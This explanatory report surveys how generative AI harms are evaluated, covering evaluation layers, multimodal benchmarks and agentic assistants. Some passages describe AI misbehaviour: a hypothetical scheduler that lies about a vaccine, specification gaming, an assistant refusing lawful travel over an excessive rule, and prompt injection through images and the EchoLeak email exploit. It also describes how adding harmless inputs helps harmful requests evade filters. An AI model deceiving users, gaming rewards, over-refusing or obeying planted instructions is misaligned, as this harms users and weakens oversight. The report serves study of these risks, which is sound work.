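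Results from different layers can conflict. Suppose developers halve a chatbot's error rate while its use triples. The chatbot then makes 50% more false statements, although it does better on a capability test. Whether the public ends up worse informed depends on what people would have read instead and on how quickly anyone corrects the errors. The Pentagon picture did much of its damage because news outlets repeated it, and no one could have predicted that by testing an image generator.

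### The tests that existed in October 2023

Weidinger and colleagues also listed every relevant safety evaluation they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included a paper or online report if it described a way of testing for harm and gave results for a generative AI system. They sorted the tests by kind of harm, layer and type of output.

Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, report that 85.6% of the tests concerned the capability layer, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. About 75% of the tests examined text, only four examined audio, and none examined video.

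Coverage was narrow even where there were many tests. Of the 83 tests of representational harm, 60 covered only text and 17% dealt with links between binary gender and occupation. This focus came partly from two early benchmarks, Winogender and WinoBias, which researchers built to check whether a program could work out whom a pronoun referred to. Others reused them as general tests of bias, and later tests of image generators covered the same links between gender and jobs.

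The counts reflect what one group of people knew, so another group might have found more. ChatGPT was also less than a year old, which left little time to study its effects on society. Some scarcity at the systemic layer was therefore unavoidable in 2023, but lack of time is a weaker justification now.

### What has filled the gaps since

*Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tests four systems that generate video with sound. Three AI judges assessed 32,592 clips, and 49% were classified as harmful by at least two judges. Individual judges classified between 38.5% and 58.5% as harmful, so the result depends heavily on the choice of judge. Because the clips were generated for a safety test, the percentage is a poor guide to what ordinary users see.

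Researchers have also paid more attention to human interaction, including in the recent experiments on sycophancy and manipulation. But most safety tests still score single answers, according to reviews cited in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*. Tests that run over several turns are often designed for users who are attackers, so they don't detect harms such as overreliance, which can develop slowly when a well-meaning user talks to a chatbot.

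Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, try to cover such harms with 809 measures of how a model treats its user. For example, a model scores well if it helps a student reason towards an answer and badly if it simply does the work. They tested ten models in 48,540 conversations of six turns each. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. Another model played the users, so the results show how models treat simulated users but cannot establish an effect on anyone's well-being. Weidinger and colleagues (2023) thought that simulating participants was too immature a method to support responsible decisions.

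Even a capability test may not be a test of the product people use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that results on two safety and bias benchmarks varied with the search settings and with whether researchers used a chat window or a programming interface. The study covered only one family of models, so the difference may be larger or smaller for others.

Developers have been reporting less about some social effects. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each one from 0 to 3 for its detail on each of seven subjects, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap arises because the team found many of the outside sources by searching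 for evaluations of these subjects.

The fall in scores for environmental impact is harder to explain away. Developers averaged 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those released three years later. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that the environment had become "a touchy subject", and another said the political climate led the company to downplay bias. The scores measure how much developers disclose, so a company may still run tests it doesn't publish. Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on society as a whole because these depend on how people use a model.

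### Small effects on very many people

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, OpenAI said in December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that using a chatbot causes a severe mental health crisis in one user in 10,000 each year:

Extra cases = number of users × extra risk per user = 1,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 120,000

If 1,000 people used the chatbot in a year-long trial, the expected number of cases would be 0.1. The chance of seeing none would be 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, in which case the researchers might report that the product seemed safe.

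Finding a case would not settle the matter either, because people also have crises without chatbots. Say that 10 people in 10,000 would have had one anyway and that the chatbot raises this to 11. Researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, need roughly this many people in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.0010 and p₂ = 0.0011, n is about 1.65 million people in each group, so the trial needs 3.3 million altogether. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial of emotional dependence had 981.

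This arithmetic shows that a small trial can find no harm even when the harm across a society is very large. It is not evidence that such a harm exists. If the true risk is one in a million, the number of cases falls to 1,200, and if the risk is zero there are none. Benefits also grow with the number of users, so a chatbot that persuaded one lonely user in 5,000 to see a doctor in time might prevent more crises than it caused.

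### Methods for the systemic layer

The easiest way to get such numbers is from companies' own records. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) relays figures from a ChatGPT product lead, including 250 million weekly users of voice functions and 1.5 billion images generated each week. These data can show how many people a fault might reach, but they rarely show what those people would have done without the product, which one must know before attributing an outcome to it. Outsiders also depend on the company's definitions. For example, OpenAI decides which requests count as "search-like" when it compares ChatGPT with Google.

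Studies that follow users for a long time can measure outcomes. If researchers decide at random who gets a chatbot, they can attribute later differences between the groups to the chatbot. The year-long survey of Character.AI users could not do this because users chose for themselves whether to continue. Even a good randomized trial can mislead about a whole society. For example, it might show that job applicants who write their letters with a chatbot get more interviews, but if every applicant does so, the total number of interviews may not change.

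*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) suggests releasing systems the way drugs are trialled, starting with small controlled groups and expanding gradually. Researchers could then also compare people who have a new system with people who are still waiting for it. The drawback is that some people must use the system before anyone knows whether it is safe.

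To assess effects on work, economists can compare what a model can do with the tasks that make up each job. This can forecast which jobs are exposed, but not whether the people in them will become more productive or lose their jobs. Employment statistics show changes in employment, but interest rates, trade and much else also affect them. To separate these causes, economists look for natural experiments, such as a policy that speeds up adoption in one region and not in another. Casper and colleagues also cite labour-market research that the AI company Anthropic published in 2026. A developer can see which tasks people give to its models, but moving a task to a model does not necessarily eliminate a job.

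Simulations give researchers more control. ImpactBench runs each scenario with a teenage and an adult user who have the same goals, so if the model's replies consistently differ, it is probably responding to age. Researchers could use the same method to vary how many people see a rumour or how quickly fact-checkers respond. But a simulation cannot show that AI caused a change in the real world, because its results follow from its designers' assumptions about how people behave. Simulations are most useful before a model is released, when its real-world effects cannot yet be observed.

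Monitoring public information works best when AI produces the harmful material itself, because analysts don't have to rule out other causes. They may still be unable to tell which system made it. Casper and colleagues cite an estimate by the Internet Watch Foundation that realistic deepfake videos appearing to show child sexual abuse increased by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. The percentage reveals little about scale, because a rise from 10 videos to 2,610 is the same percentage increase as one from 1,000 to 261,000. It also depends on how thoroughly analysts search. Casper and colleagues also cite a UNICEF figure that comes closer to the number of victims. In 11 countries, 1.2 million children reported that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes within the past year, a figure that leaves out children who never found out.

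It is harder to show that AI caused something to disappear. Weidinger and colleagues describe a 2023 study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The study compared activity on the site between places with different access to a generative AI system. If activity falls more where access is easier, AI is the likely cause, provided that nothing else changed in those places at the same time.

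Each method has a different weakness, so there is a good case for combining them. *CIRCLE* (2026) describes a six-stage cycle that starts by asking the people concerned what matters to them, includes adversarial testing, and ends with long-term monitoring. The timing of evaluations remains a problem, because a technology's effects become clearer as the technology becomes harder to change. This is known as Collingridge's dilemma. Developers can reduce the problem by updating software after release, but an update can't reverse some harms, such as the loss of a website whose contributors have left.

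### People who never used the system

Multiplying the risk to one user by the number of users leaves out harms to everyone else. *Mapping the individual, social and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) reviews 167 papers and sorts the harms in them into 14 categories, each at up to three levels: individual, social and biospheric. The biospheric level covers ecosystems and the people and animals that depend on them.

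Several examples of societal risk involve no user. Mining the metals for computer hardware can injure workers and break up local communities. Data centres need water for cooling. Poachers can hack the tracking data that conservationists collect on protected animals. A single stereotyped picture may offend one viewer, but millions of them can change how a society sees everyone in a group, including people who have never used the software. Societies may also come to depend on supply chains that they can no longer easily change, while the damage from mining and emissions continues.

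A list of harms to individuals tends to miss these effects because they are indirect and build up slowly. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that this also distorts comparisons of harms and benefits, since the harms that are easiest to count get the most weight. They are right that unmeasured harms shouldn't be counted as zero, but those harms don't necessarily outweigh the benefits, some of which are just as indirect.

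Their own counts need similar care, because they show what academics had chosen to study by 2023, not how large each danger is. Bias and prejudice appear in 71 of the 167 papers, environmental effects at the biospheric level in 19, and extreme or catastrophic risks in only two. They see a "visibility gap" between this research and international summits, which have concentrated on catastrophe.

### Who should do the work

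Weidinger and colleagues give the main responsibility for each layer to whoever is best placed to examine it. Model developers test capability, and companies that build products on those models study how people use them. Governments and other outsiders assess systemic impact because they have specialist knowledge and public data. Governments also have a lasting duty to protect the public. Weidinger and colleagues would keep the tests that assure safety secret from developers, as MLCommons does with its prompts, because a measure that becomes a target stops being a good one (Goodhart's law).

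This division is weak because outsiders need information that companies hold. Reuel and colleagues note that only developers can report authoritatively on matters such as the working conditions of data labellers. About 8% of the developers' reports mentioned those conditions. One developer told them that evaluations often run only if they help a product succeed, if they affect business figures or "if regulation forces us". They interviewed only ten people, but the remark fits the decline in environmental reporting and is a good argument for making some disclosures compulsory.

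*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) draws on ten years of community-led audits to argue that evaluators mostly need evidence about outcomes, which they can collect from the people affected without seeing inside a model. On this view, secrecy is not the main obstacle. The argument is convincing when a system refuses people a benefit, since they can compare their letters and find a pattern, but not for harms such as the system's electricity use, which nobody can work out from those letters.

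Public data also have gaps. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* mentions migrant children who are missing from official registries. A government that relied on those registries to assess an AI system would overlook these children, so assessors have to look for them by other means.

### Why no assessment is neutral

Weidinger and colleagues argue that every evaluation involves value judgments, because somebody has to choose which harm to measure, how to measure it and how much of it is acceptable. An economist who counts jobs may find no harm from AI, while one who measures pay or autonomy finds a great deal.

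An assessment also depends on who the judges are and how researchers combine their answers. *Position* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences in which people disagreed about more than 30% of the examples, and plain mistakes explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. Researchers who reduce such answers to a single label therefore discard real differences of opinion and can lose a minority's objections. Measuring can also do harm, for instance when evaluators ask people in danger to state their ethnicity or sexual orientation.

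People's values shape which questions they ask about a risk, but the answers can still be right or wrong. Two economists who disagree about whether jobs or pay matter more can accept each other's figures. However, no measurement can determine how much harm is acceptable, such as how many extra overdoses a society should tolerate in exchange for a useful chatbot. Weidinger and colleagues want expert groups, democratic institutions or public deliberation to set such limits, with a voice for the people most affected. If a company sets its own limit and announces only that its product has passed, the public can't see the limit or object to it.

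## What changes when systems handle images, sound and video?

The 2022 taxonomy excluded systems that combine language with other kinds of data. In their 2023 paper proposing three layers of evaluation, Weidinger and colleagues merged several existing taxonomies into one that also covers images, sound and video. They conclude that multimodal systems add no new top-level risk areas, although the risks within those areas can take different forms.

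| Area in the 2023 taxonomy | What it includes | An example beyond text |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | Unfair portrayal, worse performance for some groups, toxic content | An image generator mostly draws women when asked for a "nurse" |
| Misinformation | False beliefs, loss of trust in public information, pollution of shared sources | A court dismisses genuine footage as synthetic |
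| Information and safety | Leaking or inferring private or dangerous information | A model reproduces private pictures from its training data |
| Malicious use | Influence campaigns, fraud, defamation, security threats | A scammer phones in the voice of someone the victim trusts |
| Human autonomy and integrity | Use of a person's likeness without consent, manipulation, overreliance, misappropriated work | Someone makes a deepfake of a person who never agreed to it |
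| Socioeconomic and environmental | Unequal access, environmental damage, worse jobs, harm to creative work, exploitative labour | Data labellers have to watch disturbing videos |

The claim is true partly because the areas changed. In 2022 the fifth area was "human-computer interaction harms", which did not obviously cover deepfake victims who had never used the system. The 2023 list still has six areas, but the fifth has a new name and includes the use of someone's identity or likeness without consent.

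### Likeness, voices and photographs

Suppose a man makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague. This is hard to place in the 2022 taxonomy, because the picture is invented and so leaks no private fact, and he isn't trying to defraud anyone. The 2023 taxonomy has an entry for it under autonomy and integrity. If he publishes the picture to ruin her reputation, it is also defamation, which comes under malicious use. If people believe the picture is real, it is misinformation as well.

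Voice cloning, in which software imitates a particular person's voice from a recording, is a harder test. In *Not My Voice!*, Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) tried to classify 35 incidents involving speech generators with existing taxonomies and found the categories difficult to reconcile. They object that the 2023 taxonomy ties impersonation to fraud, although people also imitate voices to influence elections or provoke others. This is a little unfair, since the entry on likeness explicitly includes audio. They argue more convincingly that "malicious use" is too broad a heading to help anyone decide what to do. For example, a bank can stop accepting voices as proof of identity, but that does nothing about a fake recording of a politician.

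Some of the cases that Hutiri and colleagues describe involve no impersonation. Companies used recordings of voice actors to build synthetic voices, sometimes under contracts from 2005 or 2016, when the actors could not have foreseen this use. The companies wanted a certain kind of voice, such as a woman with a North American accent, and did not care whose it was. Listeners are not necessarily deceived, but the actors lose income. Hutiri and colleagues call this "identity hijack" and count it as a new harm. It could also fit under misappropriation in the 2023 list, so whether it is new depends on how specific the categories should be.

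Identifying a stranger from a photograph fits the old categories more easily. If someone photographs a woman on a train and asks an assistant who she is, a correct answer falls under inferring private information, which was already on the 2022 list. A wrong answer would count as misinformation, as with other inferences. But the entry on private information was mostly about traits that a model could infer from a person's own writing, whereas here the assistant uses a picture that the woman may not know was taken.

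### Why the same risk takes a different form

Compositional harm arises from a combination of elements that are each harmless alone. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of the caption "these smell bad", which is harmless under a picture of a skunk but may be harassment under a picture of a group of people. A genuine video of a military exercise becomes misinformation if the soundtrack describes an invasion. Even a perfectly accurate filter will miss these harms if it checks each element separately. Text alone can have the same problem, as when a chatbot replies "I agree with you" to a hateful remark, but a system that handles several kinds of data has many more ways to produce it.

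A system also has to be more specific when it generates a picture than when it writes text. A story can mention a wedding without describing the clothes, the building or the couple, but a picture has to show some of these, so it has to show some culture's wedding even if the user named none. A chatbot can say that wedding customs vary, which is difficult to do in a single image.

There is evidence that image generators fill in such details in a biased way. Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023), in *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, cite studies in which the models of the time defaulted to Western weddings, meals and clothing, and drew only heterosexual "couples" and "families". None of these pictures is wrong on its own, and the bias appears only across many of them, as it does when a language model makes nearly every doctor a man. A user can avoid the default by asking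 for a Nigerian wedding, but then the people the default leaves out have to do the extra work.

Images can also do more harm than words with the same content. Weidinger and colleagues write that violent or sexual material has a greater "shock factor" in a picture than in a description, though they do not measure the difference. If they are right, a rate of harmful output that is tolerable for text may be too high for images, and people who label images for safety tests face a greater risk than those who label text.

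People may also trust a voice or a video more than a written message. Weidinger and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 and 2021 in which misinformation was more convincing in audiovisual form or video than in text. These results may not hold now that most people have heard of deepfakes. But when the public is more suspicious of recordings, someone caught on a genuine one can claim that it is fake.

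Some banks and tax offices also identify customers by voice. Hutiri and colleagues include two incidents in which journalists cloned their own voices to show how this could fail. The journalists lost no money, so these cases demonstrate a risk rather than an actual harm.

All this limits how far testers can reuse tests designed for text, which were still by far the most common kind in 2023. One shortcut is to transcribe speech or caption images, then test the text. Weidinger and colleagues consider this a useful first step, but a transcript loses sarcasm and doesn't record whose voice the system used. Captions can also add errors. If captioning software labels masked athletes as men by default, a test for gender bias will partly measure the captioning software's bias.

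### What goes in and what comes out

Most of the examples so far concern what a system produces. Other risks come from what people put into it, and these can arise even if the system replies only in text.

A user who uploads a photograph of a kitchen table may not notice the prescription or bank letter lying on it. An assistant that reads the picture then has information the user never decided to share. The existing privacy entry covers this if the assistant later repeats the information or draws a conclusion from it. It less clearly covers the collection itself, since the 2023 definition refers to leaking, generating or inferring private information.

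Bystanders fit these taxonomies even less well. When someone uses a voice assistant in a café, the microphone may also pick up the people at the next table. They are not users and have not agreed to be recorded, and the recording may intrude on their privacy even if the assistant's answer is harmless. Barnett (2023), in *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models*, notes that a voice can identify a person much as a fingerprint does, so a recording without names may not be anonymous.

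An image or a recording can also contain instructions that a model reads as commands. A user may put them there, hoping that the model will check an image less strictly than a typed request. Or a third party may plant them where the user's assistant will come across them, which is most dangerous when the assistant is an agent that operates a computer. A category called "malicious use" suggests only attacks by users, although in the second case the user is the victim.

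Most lists of risks include little about inputs. Weidinger and colleagues classified the tests in their survey only by type of output, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Taxonomies for a single medium tend to have the same gap because they cover systems that generate content. Barnett, for example, excluded speech-to-text software.

### Taxonomies for a single kind of output

Three taxonomies look at images, audio in general, and speech. They differ in their evidence as well as their subject.

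| | Bird and colleagues | Barnett | Hutiri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Images generated from text | Generated music, speech and other sound | Generated speech |
| Evidence | Research literature | 171 research papers | 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023, plus existing taxonomies |
| Main division | Discrimination and exclusion; harmful misuse; misinformation and disinformation | Music, speech or both, then compared with DeepMind's six areas for text | How the victim was exposed, and what the people responsible intended |
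| Place of likeness or impersonation | Misinformation and disinformation | Fraud, and misinformation | Several separate harms to the person whose voice it is |

Bird and colleagues list 22 risks. They call a risk "observed" if researchers have investigated it empirically, and "anticipated" if researchers have only predicted it. They added four of the risks themselves, including bias against dialects and harm to the people who moderate images before release, after they found no predictions or studies of them.

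Bird and colleagues' most useful addition is a distinction between two groups that a list for text can easily conflate. "Data sources" are the people who made the training images, such as artists and photographers, and "data subjects" are the people who appear in them. The two can disagree, as when a photographer is happy to license a picture that the person in it wants removed. A company that has settled its copyright problem may therefore still have a problem with consent. Bird and colleagues mention sex workers, whose pictures are common in training data but whose interests rarely come up when people discuss explicit images.

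Barnett's review most directly supports the claim that these systems add no new top-level categories of harm. It found harms from audio in all six areas of DeepMind's taxonomy for text, though sometimes in a different form. For example, the interaction harms for text mainly involved users trusting a chatbot too much, while those for music involved musicians feeling that a piece they made with AI was no longer their own.

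This support is limited, because only 16 of the 171 papers discussed any harm, usually in one to three sentences, whereas 112 mentioned a possible benefit to society. Barnett also had to stretch some areas to fit the harms, and if the headings are this flexible, almost any harm will fit under one of them. For example, Barnett put the use of voice recordings to identify people in the last area, along with unemployment and energy use, although it looks much more like an information hazard.

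The same review describes a harm to people whose voices are recorded for research. Many collections of recorded speech contain only a handful of speakers, and researchers use them repeatedly. Someone who agreed to read sentences aloud for one project may have their voice used in dozens of later systems.

Hutiri and colleagues depart furthest from the lists of risks for text models. They classify victims by how a synthetic voice affects them. A person can be the subject of the voice, interact with it, suffer because of it, or be excluded from it. They also classify those responsible by whether they created the system or only used it, and whether they intended harm.

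Their analysis of "swatting" shows why this helps. In a swatting attack, someone makes a false emergency call, here with a synthetic voice, to send armed police to a home or close down a school. The voice deceives the police officers, who also carry out the raid. The family in the house never hears the voice, but they may be injured or have their home damaged. A list of harms would include fraud or physical injury, but not the connection between the caller, the police and the family.

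Other incidents involve people who have died. One social media channel used synthetic voices to make murdered children appear to describe their own deaths. Hutiri and colleagues count this as a violation of the children's right to decide about their own identity, and separately record the distress it can cause relatives.

The scheme fits less neatly for people whom speech generators exclude. Hutiri and colleagues found no incidents of stereotyping or of software failing to reproduce an accent, but they included both harms because they expect them to occur. Newspapers are unlikely to report a missing accent, such as Glaswegian, in a speech generator.

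### Testing combinations of text and images

Two benchmarks from 2026 test how systems respond to harmful requests that use more than one kind of data. The first, *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models that can both read and produce text and images, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

They began with descriptions of harmful results and then wrote several requests that should lead to each one. For images, they turned each of 781 descriptions into four kinds of request, and for text, they turned each of 1,226 into three:

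781 × 4 + 1,226 × 3 = 6,802 test cases

Because the intended result stays the same, a difference in harmful responses between, say, editing one picture and combining two should come from the form of the request. Three AI models judged whether each response was harmful. Their severity ratings closely matched human ratings on a sample (correlation 0.96). The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, with every category of harm weighted equally.

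| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Make an image from text | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Edit an image | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Combine two images | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Edit an image over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| Answer a text request in text | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Respond in text to an image | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| Respond in text to an image and text together | 12.7% | 36.0% |

Both systems failed more often when producing images than when producing text. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers have made text safer than images. This is probably right for GPT-5, where the gap is large, but the comparison between text and images is less controlled than the one between kinds of image request. The researchers tried to elicit different harmful results in text and in images, and the Gemini figures come from two models, one for each type of output.

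The text results give slight evidence of compositional harm. GPT-5 failed about twice as often when the harmful meaning was split between an image and a written request as when it was entirely in one or the other. Gemini 2.5 did not show this pattern.

Most of the open models did worst on the simplest task, making an image from text. OmniGen2 produced harmful images in 55.8% of those cases but in only 17.4% when the request was spread over several turns. The lower rate may reflect limited ability rather than greater safety, since a model that cannot follow four rounds of editing will fail to produce harmful and harmless pictures alike. Such a model may become more dangerous as it improves. Lee and colleagues report that more capable open models produced harmful output more often, but their correlations rest on only four models.

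### Testing video with sound

*Multi2AV-Safety* is a benchmark for generators that make video with sound from any mixture of text, images, audio and video. Its 11,024 test cases cover all 11 combinations of two or more of these input types.

The researchers also recorded which inputs are harmful in each case. In 1,450 cases, each input is harmless alone but the combination is harmful, which they call "composed harm". In 7,224 cases, which they call "diluted harm", only some inputs are harmful. In the remaining 2,350, all inputs are harmful.

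The three AI judges sometimes missed harm that depended on picture and sound together, so the researchers based their results on the majority verdict of three human experts, who reviewed every clip. All three experts agreed on 96% of the clips, while all three AI judges agreed on 62%. Other benchmarks that rely on automatic judges may also be unreliable, especially when the harm comes from a combination of inputs.

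The open model LTX-2 produced the intended harm in 92% of cases. Seedance 2.0, a commercial service with its own safeguards, did so in 34%, but its rate ranged from under 6% to 66% depending on the combination of inputs. An average over all combinations would therefore be a poor estimate of the risk for a company that plans to offer only one of them.

The researchers also tested eight filters meant to catch harmful requests before they reach a generator. Two could examine all four kinds of input, and the better of them caught only 71.5% of harmful requests. Harmless material made harmful requests harder to detect. The filter caught 88% of four-input requests when every input was openly harmful, but 56% when only one was. To check that the harmless material was responsible, the researchers added harmless inputs to the same harmful one, and detection fell from 73% to 56%.

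A new filter by the same team caught 86% of all the cases and raised fewer false alarms than the other two. Its training included examples that compare the risk of each input with the risk of the inputs combined. This suggests that developers can reduce compositional harm, though the team tested the filter on its own benchmark, which is a favourable test.

### Which categories carried over

Six of *UniSAFE*'s categories are the same for text and images: violence, sexual content, hate, illegal or dangerous activity, forgery, and disturbing content. These categories work well for both because a tester can recognise them from what an output depicts or describes.

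The remaining categories differ between text and images. Legal rights, which covers copyright and the use of someone's likeness to sell things, is a category only for images, while cybersecurity, privacy, and scams are categories only for text. Leaving privacy out for images is hard to justify, since image generators can reproduce private pictures from their training data. *Multi2AV-Safety* has just five categories (violence, sexual content, illegal activity, hate, and politically sensitive material), and none is specific to sound or video.

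The benchmarks have therefore kept the categories easiest to carry over from text, and they barely cover the harms that Hutiri and colleagues found in real incidents. *Multi2AV-Safety* would not count a video as harmful if its generator copied a living actor's voice without permission and used it to read a weather forecast.

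## What changes when assistants act for their users?

Gabriel and colleagues define an advanced AI assistant as an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language and acts for a user in line with what that user expects. In their example, an assistant booking a restaurant table may ask what food the user likes, check the user's calendar, search the web, offer options and fill in the booking form.

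Meeting a user's expectations is harder than following their instructions. An assistant asked for the cheapest flight to Rome might book one that leaves at four in the morning and has two connections. That follows the instruction but would surprise the user, so the assistant should have asked first. Gabriel and colleagues recommend such check-ins at key decisions, but an assistant that asks about every step saves its user little work.

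### Four features of agency

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and names four features that increase it, especially in combination. Each is easy to see in an assistant that reads its user's email and books and pays for travel.

- **Underspecification:** The system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it. The user writes "get me to the Lisbon conference" and names no airline.
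- **Directness of impact:** The system's actions affect the world without a person in between. The assistant pays before anyone has looked at the booking.
- **Goal-directedness:** The system behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a measurable objective, such as the lowest fare.
- **Long-term planning:** The system's decisions depend on one another over time. The hotel dates follow from the flight, and the taxi from both.

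A factory robot can work for days without an operator, but Chan and colleagues say it lacks agency because its actions affect only the product it is making. They also compare a search engine with a system that writes a literature review from a topic. The second system chooses the relevant papers, so its user doesn't have to choose them and can't. A user who never sees the flights an assistant rejected is in the same position.

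Chan and colleagues argue that calling software an agent doesn't excuse the people who made it. An employer can be liable for harm done by an employee it hired negligently, and they say companies can likewise be held responsible for their systems. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't settle which company should be responsible when one trains the model, another sells the assistant and a third runs the booking site.

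### Who gains and who loses

An AI system is aligned if it acts in line with the goals and values it ought to serve. Gabriel and colleagues argue that this involves four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone. The table applies the eight resulting cases to the travel assistant.

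| Who gains | Who loses | What the travel assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | Talk the user into a trip that is easier to book |
| Assistant | Society | Spread a false rumour of a rail strike so that its user accepts a flight |
| User | Society | Hold rooms in five hotels until the user decides |
| Developer | User | Recommend a worse hotel that pays the developer a commission |
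| Developer | Society | Avoid local tourist taxes to make the developer's service look cheap |
| Society | User | Refuse to book lawful travel because of an excessive security rule |
| Nobody | User | Book the wrong month |
| Nobody | Society | Mishandle names from some countries, so that those travellers miss flights |

This scheme covers some behaviour that other lists classify badly. Sycophancy, for example, can benefit the developer at the user's expense if flattery keeps people using the assistant.

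The word "disproportionately" is hard to apply because a personal assistant is supposed to favour its user. Getting them the last seat on a train, for example, is no fault. Gabriel and colleagues want society to settle the limits through a fair process of public deliberation, so testers have no agreed limits to apply today. The outcome alone may not show what went wrong either. A user could end up in a bad hotel because of a commission or because of a poor search.

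### Lack of skill and the wrong goal

Gabriel and colleagues also separate capability failures, in which the assistant lacks a skill it needs, from goal-related failures, in which it is competent but pursues the wrong goal.

An assistant may pursue the wrong goal because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fitted its training but not the situations it meets later. In one hypothetical example, an assistant that schedules meetings is trained while its user likes to meet in restaurants. When a pandemic begins, the user no longer wants to, but the assistant keeps arranging restaurant meetings and lies about how well a vaccine works to get the user to attend. A harmless real case involved DeepMind's model Gopher. Researchers gave it ten examples of sums with two unknown numbers, in which it was supposed to ask for the missing values. When they then asked it to evaluate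 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?"

A system can also learn the wrong goal because its training rewarded the wrong thing, which researchers call specification gaming. In one boat-racing game, the software earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle through the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. A travel assistant rewarded for completed bookings might similarly make bookings that nobody needs.

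Developers can reduce specification gaming by correcting the feedback they give, but this won't fix goal misgeneralisation, where the feedback was already correct and the training situations were too similar. Making an assistant more capable fixes capability failures but can make goal-related failures worse. For example, a less capable scheduler would have failed to persuade anyone about the vaccine.

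### The 2022 taxonomy when output becomes action

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents share most of their risks with chatbots, but in a more severe form. Applying the six areas of the 2022 taxonomy to the travel assistant mostly supports this, though some entries change so much that the old tests no longer fit.

**Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion.** A biased chatbot may write something demeaning, but an assistant can also discriminate through its actions. It may offer only cheap hotels to a user who writes in a certain dialect, or leave emails from people with certain names unanswered. A toxicity test would miss these allocational harms because the assistant can cause them without writing anything offensive.

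**Information hazards.** The 2022 entries mostly concern what a model memorised in training or can infer. The travel assistant is allowed to read the user's mailbox, passport number and bank card details, so the concern is where it sends that information. Privacy can be understood as the proper flow of information, which depends on who passes what to whom, and for what purpose. A clinic may properly email a patient about an appointment, and the assistant may use that email to avoid a clashing flight, but it should not reveal the appointment to the patient's employer. Gabriel and colleagues ask which privacy norms should apply when assistants deal with other people and other assistants, a question that hardly arises for a chatbot with a single user.

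Outsiders can also interfere with how an assistant handles information. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

**Misinformation harms.** In 2022 the danger was that a person would believe a false answer. If the travel assistant wrongly concludes that its user needs a visa and cancels the trip, the user is harmed even though no one believed anything false, and may not know there was a claim to check.

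**Malicious uses.** Criminals once had to carry out a model's instructions themselves, but can now delegate much of that work to an agent. In 2022, model-written code for cyberattacks was still an "anticipated" risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on roughly 30 targets. The agent carried out 80–90% of the attack by itself.

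**Human-computer interaction harms.** The 2022 taxonomy attributes overreliance to people treating a system as human. People rely on the travel assistant because it is designed to be relied on. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) predicts that trust will grow as agents take on longer tasks with less supervision, and warns that large platforms could use their agents to influence users and the businesses users reach through them. For example, a small hotel may lose guests because the assistant never suggests it, without learning why.

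**Environmental and socioeconomic harms.** Models that only write text compete with workers such as copywriters, but an assistant that acts for its user can also do most of a travel agent's job. Unequal access also changes, because an assistant can give its user an advantage over people who don't have one. For example, if assistants reserve all of a restaurant's good tables within seconds, people who phone won't be able to get one.

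### What the list leaves out

Suppose a friend emails a user "we should go to Rome in May", and the user's assistant buys two non-refundable tickets. Nobody lied, leaked a secret or meant any harm. Calling this overreliance would blame the user for trusting a product sold for this purpose. The 2022 taxonomy has no entry for actions that go beyond what the user wanted, or for goal-related failures in general. The AI Risk Repository later added a domain for system failures, which would cover both.

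Nor does a list of separate risks capture how errors build up over a long task. If an assistant gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, then:

Chance of n steps without a mistake = pⁿ

An assistant that succeeds at each step 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing a 20-step task. To complete the task 95% of the time, it would have to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time.

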